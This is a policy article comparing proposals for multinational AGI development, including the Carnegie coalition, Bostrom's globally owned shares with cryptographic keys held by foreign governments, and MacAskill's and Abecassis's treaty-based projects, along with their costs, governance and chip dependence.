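The Carnegie paper proposes a coalition without a formal international structure. Companies would pay for the data centres, and governments would speed up permits, screen one another's investments faster and agree on common safety tests. The paper suggests that the United States could also give coalition members preferential access to chips, under export rules negotiated with allies rather than imposed on them. It describes Pax Silica as a good first step, but raises the concern that its data centre plans may focus too much on the Gulf states, where Iran struck Amazon data centres in March 2026.

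Their case for moving fast rests on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre. In the model, a year's delay would cost an American centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that it takes 24 months to get such a centre running in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. This is a problem for MacAskill's project, which would have South Korea and Germany among its founders and put half of its capacity outside the United States. He thinks governments could waive environmental rules or redirect electricity, but voters who already dislike data centres might object.

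Members of this coalition would influence AI mainly by hosting data centres, because a government can tax, inspect and regulate a building on its own territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues admit that hosting does not give a government control of the models that foreign companies train there. Without a vote, a small ally could only refuse to permit the next data centre. Although the members would be democracies, the coalition would give their citizens no new way to hold anyone to account.

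#### Shares for anyone who can afford them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom regards his model as an improved version of what already exists. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps with each country limited to 20 per cent. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Investors in many countries would then have a reason to protect the project, and rivals might see less need to race against it.

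Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If the 4.2 per cent of people who live in the United States shared a project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and it concerns wealth more than power. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

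Issuing classes of shares with different voting rights could concentrate power even further. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote and each founders' share carries 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 per cent of all shares, they would carry about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but the model does not guarantee this.

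Bostrom also relies heavily on property rights, which he thinks may be more dependable than a new treaty. American officials' treatment of Intel's board in 2025 suggests this protection has limits. To discourage the host government from seizing the company, he would put some data centres abroad and give foreign governments cryptographic keys. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. With nine keyholders and a minimum of four messages, any six, but no fewer, could stop the data centres by withholding their messages. This would also settle who may use MacAskill's kill switches, a question he leaves open.

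### Delay, leaks and monopoly

Bostrom considers treaty organisations too slow for AI. Intelsat is a partial counterexample, since governments agreed on it in two years and it launched a satellite the year after. But the United States was in a hurry and its partners had little bargaining power. Forethought expects that allies who supply essential chip technology might hold out for a better deal. An AI project would also have to make decisions more often than Intelsat did. If each new model counted as a major decision, at least six governments would have to approve every release. Abecassis and colleagues want managers who can act independently under the supervision of member states, but leave the voting rules to the founding members. Those rules would probably be the hardest part to agree on.

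Leaks would also be a risk, as the theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs shows. MacAskill accepts that an international project would be harder to protect than a purely American one, but thinks government involvement could make it more secure than private companies. However, strict secrecy would also limit what the partners could learn. American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes, although the United States was its largest owner. Similar rules could prevent Dutch or Korean officials from examining a model that their governments partly owned.

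MacAskill's plan deliberately creates a monopoly, because a project with no close competitor could pause without being overtaken. He also lists the concentration and abuse of power among the project's main dangers compared with well-regulated private companies. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several should develop AGI, but notes that competition would lower prices and make it harder for a leader to stop. A monopoly would give chipmakers a single dominant customer. Governments could promise in advance to buy a very large number of chips, which would help TSMC and ASML pay for expansion. But if members had agreed not to sell the best chips elsewhere, the project could later use its position to push prices down.

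The bridge-power partnership would not have an American majority, but it would still depend on American suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that computing power in practice means American AI chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. Washington could therefore restrict the partnership's growth at any time. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the partners could threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory in return, though this would also hurt their own companies. To end the dependence, they would have to invest in their own chipmaking. Japan's planned support for one chipmaker, Rapidus, is comparable to the roughly €20 billion the EU has committed to AI computing.
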